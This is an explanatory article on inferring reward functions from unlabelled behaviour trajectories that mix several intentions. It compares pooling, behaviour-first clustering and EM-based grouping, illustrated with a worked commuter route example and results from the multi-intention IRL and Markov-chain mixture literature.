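# Clustering Behaviour Trajectories Before Reward Learning

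## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and why mixed intentions matter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent was trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The answer takes the form of a reward function, a rule that scores each step of behaviour, that would explain the record. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Engineers use IRL for tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to write down as a score, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), also saw it as a way for scientists to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing.

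Most IRL methods assume that a single reward function explains all the recorded behaviour, which is often false. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who may want to reach the shop safely one day and rush to a meeting the next. If the driver labels each trip with its purpose, the problem splits into two ordinary IRL problems, but usually there are no labels. One remedy is to group the trips by similarity and then infer a separate reward for each group, in the hope that each group holds one intention. Whether that hope is justified depends on how IRL infers rewards from behaviour.

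### From a reward to a probability of behaviour

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. In IRL the reward function is missing, and researchers write the rest as MDP\R. For a driver, the states might be road segments and the actions turns at junctions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour, such as a trip. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

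Many of the methods also assume that the reward is linear in features. Features are measurable properties of a step, such as distance on a fast road or a hard left turn, and the reward is their weighted sum:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The φs are the features and the θs are the weights. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of its feature totals multiplied by the same weights, with later steps discounted if γ is below 1. In this model, an intention is a set of weights. The careful driver puts a large penalty on risk and a small one on minutes, and the hurried driver does the reverse. Newer methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the features.

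People do not always take the best action, so IRL needs a model in which mistakes are possible but costly ones are rare. The Boltzmann model, also called noisily rational, works one action at a time:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If one action is worth one unit more than another, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at β = 1 and about 148 times as likely at β = 5. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random.

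The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues assigns probability to whole trajectories instead. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(θ · f), where f is the trajectory's list of feature totals. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature totals in the data. The argument for this form is that one should choose the distribution with the highest entropy, because it adds no assumptions beyond those averages.

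The maximum entropy and Boltzmann models can assign different probabilities to the same routes, even when the reward is the same. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turning. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the first choice evenly and then splits the shared branch again, so the two routes that share a turning get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The same recorded trips can therefore lead to different inferred weights, depending on the model. When actions have uncertain outcomes, maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. Maximum *causal* entropy, the version that Gleave and Toyer present, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

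To infer a reward, an algorithm adjusts the reward's feature weights until the observed trajectories are as probable as possible. In the maximum entropy case, each adjustment is proportional to the average feature totals in the data minus the average totals predicted under the current weights, and the fit is done when this difference reaches zero. This is a problem for mixed data because the fit depends on the trajectories only through their averages. Fifty careful trips and fifty reckless ones can produce the same reward as a hundred moderately brisk trips between the same two places.

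### Why the reward is ambiguous even with one intention

Even if every trip served the same purpose and the record of trips were endless, the reward would still be ambiguous. In the simplest case, the reward is constant everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy. Methods that look for a reward under which the observed behaviour is better or more likely than the alternatives rule out the constant reward, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour.

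Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, the multiplier does affect how often the agent errs, but only in combination with β, so the scale of the rewards is unknown if β is unknown. Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are summed, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state and a final term that discounting shrinks towards zero. The agent's actions can't change the starting-state term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

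*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, the trajectories determine the reward except for three kinds of change. The first is potential shaping. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a turn sometimes leads into a traffic jam, the driver's behaviour reveals the expected value of turning but not how the driver values each outcome. The third is any change to the reward for steps that the agent can never reach. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less than a noisy one, because its choices don't show how much worse the rejected options were.

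Much of this is harmless if the purpose is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, because any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one will do. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data, including demonstrations, are good enough for that. They also state that all their results depend on the demonstrator behaving as modelled, and human demonstrators are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

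### Mixed intentions and three ways to treat them

With several intentions a second unknown joins the first. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, write the usual model as a mixture, in which the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = ρ₁p(τ | θ₁) + … + ρ_K p(τ | θ_K)

Each θ is the set of weights for one intention, and each ρ is the share of trajectories that serve it. K is the number of groups the algorithm uses, and K\* is the true number, which the researcher may not know. In practice, the researcher has neither the θs nor the labels, which match each trajectory to its intention. Given the labels, estimating each θ would be an ordinary IRL problem, and the researcher could label a trajectory if the θs were known by finding the one that makes it most probable.

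The simplest approach is pooling, which ignores differences in intention and fits one reward to all the behaviour. This can work reasonably well. Ziebart and colleagues inferred a single "collective" set of weights from about 13,000 trips, taken from 12 weeks of location data for 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Pooling also uses all the data to estimate that one reward. But when the purposes conflict, the averaging described above may produce weights that are a compromise no driver ever acted on.

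Reward-first grouping sorts trajectories by which candidate reward best explains them. The original example, by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating group memberships and refitting the rewards. Behaviour-first grouping sorts trajectories by how similar the behaviour is, before fitting any reward. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), who drew the distinction in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe behaviour-first grouping as separating what happened from why it happened. They object that when one procedure both groups trajectories and fits rewards, a failure in either step can spread to the other, making it hard to tell which went wrong.

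The objection is fair, but grouping trajectories by behaviour before inferring rewards assumes that similar behaviour means similar intention. Two equally hurried drivers from different suburbs leave very different trajectories, while a hurried driver and a relaxed one on the same motorway may leave nearly identical ones. Reward-first grouping can in principle put the two hurried drivers together, because it compares the trade-offs they make rather than the roads they take. However, it depends more heavily on having the right model of how people choose, since that model now determines the groups as well as the rewards. Neither approach can do much to separate the two motorway drivers, because their trajectories lack the evidence that would distinguish their intentions.

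### How to tell whether it worked

A method of this kind produces both groups and rewards, so one can ask whether the groups are right, whether the model predicts behaviour, and whether the rewards reflect what people intended. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

For groups the usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the found groups with the true ones by looking at pairs. A pair of trajectories counts as an agreement if both groupings put the two together or both keep them apart. The Rand index (RI) is the fraction of pairs that agree, and the adjustment removes the agreement expected by chance from random groups of the same sizes:

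ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

An ARI of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Scores can fall below zero, and Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, show that the lowest possible is −1/2. The ARI can be lower than the number of errors suggests. Suppose an algorithm clusters three careful and three hurried trips, and puts one hurried trip with the careful ones. Its clusters match the true grouping on ten of the 15 pairs of trips, so the RI is 0.67. Chance alone would give an RI of 0.51, so the ARI is only 0.32, although just one trip in six is misassigned.

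With larger groups, the score can instead be too high. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, show that when groups differ in size, the ARI mainly reflects agreement on the large ones. Suppose that of 100 trips, 48 are careful, 48 are hurried and 4 are made for the scenery, and that an algorithm finds only two groups, putting the scenic trips in with the hurried ones. The ARI is 0.92, although the algorithm has missed one of the three intentions.

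Inferred rewards can predict behaviour well without matching what people cared about. Snoswell and colleagues report that expectation-maximization tends to converge on solutions that give the observed trajectories a high probability but fail to recover good rewards. Similarly, the Pittsburgh result shows that the pooled weights predict routes fairly well, but not whether they describe what any particular driver cared about.

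In the most practical sense, an inferred reward is faithful if little is lost by acting on it. The expected value difference measures this loss. It compares the best policy for the true reward with the best policy for the inferred reward, and is the difference between their average scores over starting states, with both scored by the *true* reward. If the first policy scores 10 and the second scores 8, the difference is 2. When there are several intentions, researchers must also decide which inferred reward to compare with which true one. Earlier researchers averaged over the demonstrations, whereas Snoswell and colleagues match the two sets of rewards directly to minimise the total loss, splitting a reward across several matches where necessary. Both methods require knowing the true rewards, which largely confines the test to simulations.

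A performance difference of zero does not mean that the inferred reward is right. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an algorithm that correctly infers that A is best but ranks C above B. As long as A is available, the agent chooses it and the error has no effect. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the worst of the three.

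Their remedy was to compare the reward functions themselves. The EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping. It then computes the correlation r between the two standardized rewards over a chosen spread of possible steps, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

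Correlation ignores scale, so two rewards that differ only in scale and shaping are at distance 0. Opposite rewards are at distance 1. Because the distance uses a square root, a correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, but no correlation at all gives about 0.71. A reward at distance 0.7 is therefore nearly worthless rather than 30% right. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward is lost, even in environments the algorithm has not seen, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps that matter there. A large distance does not always mean a large loss, because no true reward is lost where actions have no effect on what happens next, even if the inferred reward is badly wrong.

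In an experiment by Mone and colleagues, sorting trajectories correctly was not enough to recover the true rewards. Their method sorted the trajectories of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, perfectly, with an ARI of 1.00. Yet the rewards inferred from those groups were at an average EPIC distance of 0.56 from the true rewards with one IRL algorithm and 0.72 with another, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.36 and zero. Some of this error may be unavoidable for any algorithm, because EPIC can count differences in the reward for steps that no demonstrator could have taken, and behaviour cannot reveal those rewards.

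One can also test a reward by changing the environment, as in the example of the closed-off outcome, and seeing how an agent that optimizes the reward behaves. This test is demanding because demonstrations from the original environment may not help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on where an action leads, those demonstrations place essentially no constraint on the expected reward of actions whose outcomes have changed in the new one. Any success with those actions comes from something other than the demonstrations, such as a good choice of features.

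The last meaning of faithfulness is agreement with what people say they want. A researcher can show someone two trajectories and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues find that, under idealized conditions with unlimited comparisons and a known pattern of errors, comparing fragments of trajectories determines the reward for every possible step, which demonstrations cannot do. Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons require more mental effort from the person answering. Gleave and colleagues remark that people may be unable to introspect on the reward behind a complicated task, so when an inferred reward and a driver's own account disagree, either could be wrong.

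## A two-route example: pooling, sorting and missorting demonstrations

An invented example with two routes shows how sorting errors affect the inferred reward and is small enough to work by hand. Commuters walk to a station by either a dry route or a muddy one. Group A takes the dry route on 90% of trips and group B on 10%, perhaps because its members like the view from the muddy one. The groups are equally large, each choice is independent of the last, and nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

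Let θ be the extra reward a commuter gets from a dry trip. In the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1, the probability of taking the dry route is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Turned round, this gives the weight from the observed share of dry trips:

θ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Group A's weight is therefore ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and group B's is −2.20. Pooling all the trips gives p = 0.5 and a weight of 0, which describes a commuter who doesn't care about mud. No commuter is like that, even though the pooled model predicts the total traffic on each route perfectly. If a planner relied on the pooled model and sent a member of A down a random route, that person would lose 1.10 units of reward per trip on average.

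Pooling also doesn't generally return the average of the two weights, although it does in this example with equal groups. If A made up three quarters of the commuters, the average weight would be 1.10, but the pooled share of dry trips would be 70% and the pooled weight 0.85. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can learn a mixed population's average reward from anonymous choices.

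### Two opposite errors

Suppose an algorithm forms a cluster in which 80% of the trips come from A and 20% from randomly chosen members of B. The share of dry trips is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the inferred weight is 1.05, less than half the true one. Even 5% contamination lowers it to 1.82.

With only two routes this does no practical harm, since the dry route still scores higher. The error matters once a commuter has to weigh dryness against something else. If the council charged a toll worth 1.5 units on the dry route, A's members would still prefer it by 0.70, but an agent acting on the weight of 1.05 would take the muddy route.

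Now suppose the algorithm sorts single trips by the route taken, with every dry trip in one cluster and every muddy trip in the other. It misassigns only 10% of trips, but p is now 1 in the dry cluster, and no finite weight is large enough to fit that. An agent with that reward would pay any toll. If the same 10% of outsiders had been drawn at random, they would have lowered the weight to 1.52.

Longer trajectories reduce the problem. If each trajectory records three trips by one commuter, the algorithm can assign it to the dry cluster when at least two of the trips are dry. A member of A is then misassigned with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³ = 0.028. The dry cluster has a dry share of 91% and a weight of 2.31, which is slightly too high.

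| How the trips are grouped | Outsiders in A's cluster | Share of dry trips | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Pooling | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A's cluster with random outsiders | 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Single trips, sorted by route | 10% | 100% | infinite |
| Three trips, sorted by majority | 2.8% | 91% | 2.31 |
| Five trips, sorted by majority | 0.9% | 90.2% | 2.22 |

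The direction of the error depends on which B trajectories end up in A's cluster. Random contamination adds typical members of B, who mostly walk through the mud. Majority sorting adds only the B trajectories that look like A's, and in the three-trip case 68% of the trips in them are dry. It also removes A's least typical trajectories, which raises the dry share among the remaining A trajectories to 91.7%. The few misplaced B trajectories lower the cluster's dry share only to 91%. So an algorithm's mistakes will weaken the inferred preference if it sorts commuters by something unrelated to mud, such as when they leave home, and exaggerate it if it sorts them by the choices that the reward is later supposed to explain.

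The exaggeration is worst when the groups are hard to tell apart. If A took the dry route 60% of the time and B 40%, majority sorting over three trips would misassign 35% of trajectories and give A a weight of 1.15, against a true weight of 0.41. If everyone were indifferent between the routes, sorting would still produce two clusters, with weights of 1.10 and −1.10, and a researcher who looked only at the clusters would report two opposed groups that did not exist.

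Statisticians know this effect from much simpler data. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013) compared K-means, which assigns each data point entirely to the best-fitting cluster, with expectation-maximization (EM), which divides each point between clusters in proportion to how well they fit. They drew 10,000 points from two overlapping bell curves centred at −2 and 2 and started K-means at the correct answer. K-means moved the centres to −2.13 and 2.13 and made both curves too narrow. Given points from a single bell curve centred at 0, it split them into two clusters centred at about −0.77 and 0.82. They explain that hard sorting cuts the overlap out of the data, so models that fit the resulting clusters well have to differ from each other.

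Dividing each trajectory between clusters corrects the estimates in the three-trip example. A trajectory with two dry trips is nine times as likely to come from A as from B, so it should count as nine tenths A's and one tenth B's. A trajectory with one dry trip should count as one tenth A's. With these fractions, the dry share in A's cluster is exactly 90% and the weight is 2.20, even though nobody can be certain which group any one trajectory came from. However, calculating the fractions requires knowing the two groups' habits, which EM has to estimate from the same data.

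### How many choices reveal the groups

With one trip per commuter, EM cannot estimate the groups' dry shares. The data contain a single number, the 50% share of dry trips, and many populations would produce it. Everyone might be indifferent, or half the commuters might always take the dry route and the other half never. If EM starts from two equal groups with dry shares of 70% and 30%, its first update returns the same values, so it stays there. It would also stay at the true shares, 90% and 10%, if it started there, and the result could be mistaken for a successful estimate.

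Collecting more single trips does not help, because anonymous choices between two options reveal the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is persistent, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. When two populations have the same average, no test on such data can tell them apart reliably better than chance.

Two trips per commuter are enough to show that persistent differences exist. Two trips by different commuters take different routes half the time, but two trips by the same commuter do so only 18% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these rates measures persistent disagreement, and it would be zero if everyone were alike. However, two trips per commuter are not enough to identify the groups. If 61% of commuters took the dry route 82% of the time and the other 39% never took it, pairs of trips by the same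 commuter would split exactly as before, with 41% both dry, 41% both muddy and 18% one of each. But the inferred weights would be 1.52 and minus infinity instead of 2.20 and −2.20.

A third trip settles it. In the true population, 13.5% of commuters take the dry route exactly twice in three trips, whereas in the alternative one 22% do. The three-trip data give three averages: the chance that one given trip is dry (0.5), that two are (0.41) and that all three are (0.365). These are the averages of p, p² and p³ across commuters. If there are two groups, their dry shares are the two solutions of some equation p² = sp − q. Multiplying by p and averaging gives two equations:

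0.41 = 0.5s − q
0.365 = 0.41s − 0.5q

The solution is s = 1 and q = 0.09, so p² − p + 0.09 = 0 and p is 0.9 or 0.1. Since the average is 0.5, the two groups must be equal in size. This calculation recovers each group's p and relative size without sorting the trajectories.

For K groups, the unknowns are K dry shares and K − 1 group sizes, or 2K − 1 numbers. A trajectory of m repeated binary choices can contain from 0 to m dry ones. The frequencies of these m + 1 outcomes must add up to 1, so only m of them are independent. So m must be at least 2K − 1, which means three choices for two groups and five for three. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Henry Teicher with proving that this many choices is also enough. It also illustrates the case of two groups and only two choices, where the estimates spread over a set of equally good solutions that no amount of data can narrow to one.

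The choices do not all have to be at the same fork. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) extends the rule to choices of different kinds, as long as 2K − 1 of them separate the groups. Fewer choices can be enough when each has more options. According to *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026), four periods can be enough to identify three groups when the outcome has three possible values, compared with five for binary choices.

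Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a realistic amount of data. *Learning Arbitrary Statistical Mixtures of Discrete Distributions* (2015) reports that when the number of choices is only a constant multiple of 2K − 1, the number of trajectories required for an accurate answer grows exponentially with K. Small groups and groups with similar habits increase the number required further.

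The rule also assumes that each commuter's choices are independent of one another once the group is known. If every commuter were indifferent but picked a route on Monday and kept to it all week, every trajectory would be entirely dry or entirely muddy. The calculation above would find two groups with extreme preferences, and nothing in the data would contradict it. Economists can allow for some of this dependence, but they need longer records. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) assumes at least six periods when the model includes the previous choice, compared with three in a simpler setting without it.

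### Trajectories through many states

Most demonstrations are sequences of many states, and theorists usually study them as mixtures of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. An agent following a fixed policy in an MDP produces such a chain, so people with different policies produce a mixture. Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains*, give the example of a maps app whose users may want to get directions, find a nearby business or only see where they are, and never tell the app which.

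They prove that trajectories of three states can be enough to recover every chain in the mixture. For each middle state, their algorithm tabulates how often each starting state leads through it to each final state. Within one chain, the start and the end are independent once the middle state is known, so each table is a sum of K simple tables, one per chain. A matrix decomposition separates these up to an unknown mixing. The algorithm undoes the mixing using the fact that the same step from one state to another appears as the first half of some trajectories and the second half of others.

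The theorem requires at least twice as many states as chains, a positive probability of starting in each state under every chain, and a technical condition that almost all mixtures satisfy. It also assumes the frequencies of three-state trajectories are known exactly. Gupta and colleagues leave the theory for noisy frequencies open, though in simulations with six states and three chains their algorithm had 10% to 90% less error than EM and ran over ten times faster. On listening records from the music site Last.fm, the algorithm was slightly worse than EM at identifying which user a three-state sequence came from.

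Real behaviour can easily be one of the exceptions. With three-state trajectories, the chains have to differ in *every* state (*Markovletics*, 2024). Commuters who differ only over one muddy path do not meet that condition. Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2023), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees*, found that if one chain consists of disconnected parts, such as two sections of a website with no link between them, the original algorithm blends the chains and produces transitions that never occur. Their version handles many such cases and helps to choose the number of chains.

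The algorithm in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) needs longer trajectories but recovers the group of each one. It estimates from each trajectory how states follow one another, uses the whole dataset to filter out noise, and then links pairs of trajectories whose estimates are close. Ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the groups, it sorts every trajectory correctly, with high probability, given about K²S trajectories of length K^(3/2) times the mixing time. S is the number of states, and the mixing time is roughly the number of steps before the current state stops depending on the starting state.

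Those constants can be very large. Every two groups must both reach some state and action at least a fraction α of the time, and their next-state probabilities after it must differ by at least Δ. The stated bound on the number of trajectories grows as 1/Δ⁸ and the bound on their length as 1/Δ⁶, so halving Δ multiplies them by 256 and 64. Kausik and colleagues call these dependences conservative. They tested the algorithm on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an 8-by-8 grid, one of which tended to push the agent towards bad squares. The algorithm labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starting points.

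In the MDP version, Δ measures a difference in how the *environment* responds to an action. Kausik and colleagues deliberately used the same policy in both grids so that only the environment differed. Mixed intentions are usually the reverse case, in which the commuters share the same paths but choose differently among them. Δ is then zero and the guarantee does not apply. A researcher can avoid this problem by ignoring the actions and treating the movements as a plain Markov chain, in which different policies produce different transitions. The guarantee then applies to groups that behave differently, which may or may not have different rewards.

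Later work shows how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. In the three-trip example, majority sorting is the best possible rule, so even someone who knew both groups' habits exactly would misassign 2.8% of trajectories. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) proves a similar lower limit on error for Markov chains, even when every chain is known. In *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025) find that the lowest achievable error rate falls roughly exponentially with the product of trajectory length and a measure of how differently the two most similar groups behave. The measure gives more weight to frequently visited states. The commuters follow the same pattern, with errors of 10%, 2.8% and 0.9% for one, three and five trips. Adding more trajectories of the same length doesn't lower this limit, and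 it makes a perfect sorting less likely because each added trajectory could be atypical enough to be missorted.

Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit. It first sorts the trajectories roughly, estimates each group's transitions from that sorting, and then reassigns each trajectory once, to the group most likely to have produced it. They criticise the earlier conditions for assuming that some frequently visited state separates each pair of groups. If visits are spread evenly over many states, doubling the number of states makes the trajectory length that Kausik and colleagues require eight times as long, while the length that Lee and colleagues require becomes about four times as long.

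### From groups to rewards

These theorems on Markov chains recover transition probabilities or group labels, not rewards. A researcher must still infer a reward from each group, and that inference is ambiguous even for a single intention. Among the commuters, for example, a cluster with a weight of 1.05 could be a contaminated version of A, but it could equally be a pure group that cares as much about mud as A does and chooses more erratically.

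Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) address both problems in *TRAIL-IRL*. Their model gives every trajectory one of K rewards and one of H temperatures, where a higher temperature means more random choices. They prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures, the group sizes and the numbers K and H. The result requires that the environment is known, every state can be reached from every other, the rewards are in a standard form that removes shaping and scale, and people choose as the model assumes. Trajectories of 2KH|S| − 1 steps are long enough, where |S| is the number of states. With one state and one temperature, this is the familiar 2K − 1. With two rewards and two temperatures on the 80-square grid used in their simulations, it is 639 steps, although shorter trajectories might also be enough.

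In simulations with those two rewards and two temperatures, adding more ten-step trajectories made the inferred rewards more accurate but barely improved the labels. Longer trajectories improved both. As with the commuters, the inferred rewards can become more accurate while many trajectories remain hard to place, provided that the algorithm divides doubtful ones between groups.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted a model that gave everyone the same temperature but allowed as many separate rewards as there were combinations of reward and temperature. It predicted new trajectories less well and recovered the rewards less accurately. When people want the same thing but pursue it with different consistency, such a model can represent the difference only by giving them different rewards.

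## Grouping and fitting rewards together: the puddle and highway experiments of 2011

Expectation-maximization can sort demonstrations by purpose much as it sorts commuters by habit. The difference is that demonstrations passing through many states require fitting a whole reward function to each group, whereas the commuter example only required estimating each group's share of dry trips. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues worked out how to do this in 2011, and their method is the usual starting point for multi-intention IRL. One use they had in mind was surveillance, for instance in a train station, where people behave differently depending on whether they are travelling or meeting someone.

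### One round of the algorithm

The researcher chooses K, and the algorithm gives each of the K groups random reward weights θ and a random size ρ. It then repeats two steps. The first estimates how probable it is that trajectory i belongs to group k:

z_ik = ρ_k p(τ_i | θ_k) / (ρ₁p(τ_i | θ₁) + … + ρ_K p(τ_i | θ_K))

Here p(τ_i | θ_k) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of every action in the trajectory under group k's reward. The environment's randomness cancels out because it is the same for every group. Since the probabilities multiply, small differences compound quickly. If one group's reward makes each action 10% more probable than another's, a 50-step trajectory is 117 times as probable under that reward.

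The second step updates the sizes and rewards. With known labels, the log-probability of the data would be a sum with two terms for each trajectory, one for the size of its group and one for how well the group's reward explains it. As the labels are unknown, EM weights the terms for every group by the memberships it has just estimated:

Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log ρ_k + Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log p(τ_i | θ_k)

The sizes appear only in the left-hand sum and the rewards only in the right-hand one, so the algorithm can maximize the two separately. The sizes must add up to 1, and the left-hand sum is then largest when each size equals the group's average membership:

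ρ_k = (z_1k + z_2k + … + z_Nk) / N

The right-hand sum splits into K ordinary IRL problems, one for each group. A trajectory with a membership of 0.3 in a group has a weight of 0.3 in that group's problem. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues solve each problem by fitting the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 0.5, and they call this method maximum likelihood IRL.

The EM loop can recover from a poor start, as the commuter example shows. Suppose each commuter makes three trips, and EM starts by guessing that the two groups take the dry route on 60% and 40% of trips. A trajectory with three dry trips gets a membership of 0.77 in the drier group, and one with two dry trips gets 0.60. Refitting with those memberships raises the drier group's share of dry trips to 71%, and the next three rounds raise it to 84%, 89% and then the true figure of 90%. That group's inferred weight rises from 0.41 to 2.20.

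Some later versions assign each trajectory entirely to its best-fitting group. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, describes such a loop for clustering users by their preference data for language models. Using a single group is simpler, but it can exaggerate the differences between groups, as it did when all of each commuter's trips went into one cluster.

### Acting for someone new

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wanted a program that could watch a new person briefly and then act as that person would wish. The program calculates the new trajectory's membership in each group with the same formula as before. It then averages the groups' rewards, using the memberships z_k as weights, and finds the best policy for the result:

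r′(s, a) = z₁r₁(s, a) + … + z_K r_K(s, a)

A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each state multiplied by the reward for doing so. A policy's average value under several rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward. So the best policy for the average reward, r′, earns the most on average, given what the program knows about the new person.

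If one policy is best for every group's reward, it is also best for the average, so averaging does no harm. When the groups' intentions conflict, the policy that is best on average may be bad for the person concerned. Suppose overtaking is worth 10 to a hurried driver and −20 to a careful one, and staying in lane is worth 0 to both. If the driver is 70% likely to be hurried, overtaking has an average value of 1, so the program overtakes, despite a 30% chance that the driver strongly objects.

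In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue that policies that maximize the average result are too optimistic when the reward is uncertain. They instead balance the average against the expected result in the worst cases, with a setting for how much caution the task needs. They also warn that considering only the worst cases could produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

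The average also depends on the scale of each group's reward, which behaviour does not determine unless β is known. Suppose group A takes the dry route on 90% of trips and group B takes the muddy route on 70%. With β fixed at 1, their weights are 2.20 and −0.85. A newcomer who is 30% likely to belong to A and 70% likely to belong to B gets an average weight of 0.07, so the program picks the dry route, even though the newcomer probably prefers the muddy one. This choice is right if A's members care more about mud than B's do, but wrong if they only choose more consistently.

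An average reward can lead to behaviour that contradicts the demonstrations. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives an example with one demonstrator and five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1, so the demonstrator always tries to move right. Averaging all possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the demonstrations, produces a reward under which an agent at the left end should stay there. The average includes many rewards that fit the demonstrations poorly, and together they outweigh the better ones. Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward. With several groups, the equivalent would be to act on the most probable group's reward, which avoids blending conflicting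 intentions but ignores the chance that the newcomer belongs to another group.

When two rewards conflict, *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) looks for rewards that fit behaviour between the behaviours the two encourage, rather than for weights between their two sets of weights.

All these calculations assume that the newcomer belongs to the same population as the earlier demonstrators. Someone with a new intention would be assigned a blend of the old ones. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) allows for this by giving some probability to a reward function that generated none of the earlier trajectories.

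### The puddle grid

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the grouping on a 5-by-5 grid with a goal and some puddles. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles on the way to the goal, while the other ignored them. The algorithm received 12 unlabelled trajectories, five from the puddle-avoiding expert and seven from the other. The reward features recorded whether a square was the goal, a puddle or ordinary ground.

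An earlier example in the same paper shows why it helps to group trajectories instead of fitting each one alone. Given a single short path that misses the puddles, maximum likelihood IRL infers that puddles are worse than ordinary ground. The path could also be one of many shortest paths, chosen without regard to puddles, but a dislike of puddles makes it more probable. If the expert who ignored puddles happened to miss them on one trip, a reward fitted to that trip alone could wrongly penalize puddles. Including the same expert's other trips, some of them through puddles, would correct the error.

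The researchers set K to 5 to give the algorithm some flexibility, although there were only two experts. After ten rounds it had produced two distinct policies and three copies. They report that it grouped all 12 trajectories successfully, placing the clear ones in the right clusters and dividing the ambiguous ones between clusters. One ambiguous trajectory, from the expert who ignored puddles, was given a probability of 0.3 of belonging to the puddle-avoiding expert, so the algorithm favoured the right expert but not with certainty. The paper does not give the ideal benchmark, which would be the probability calculated from both experts' true habits.

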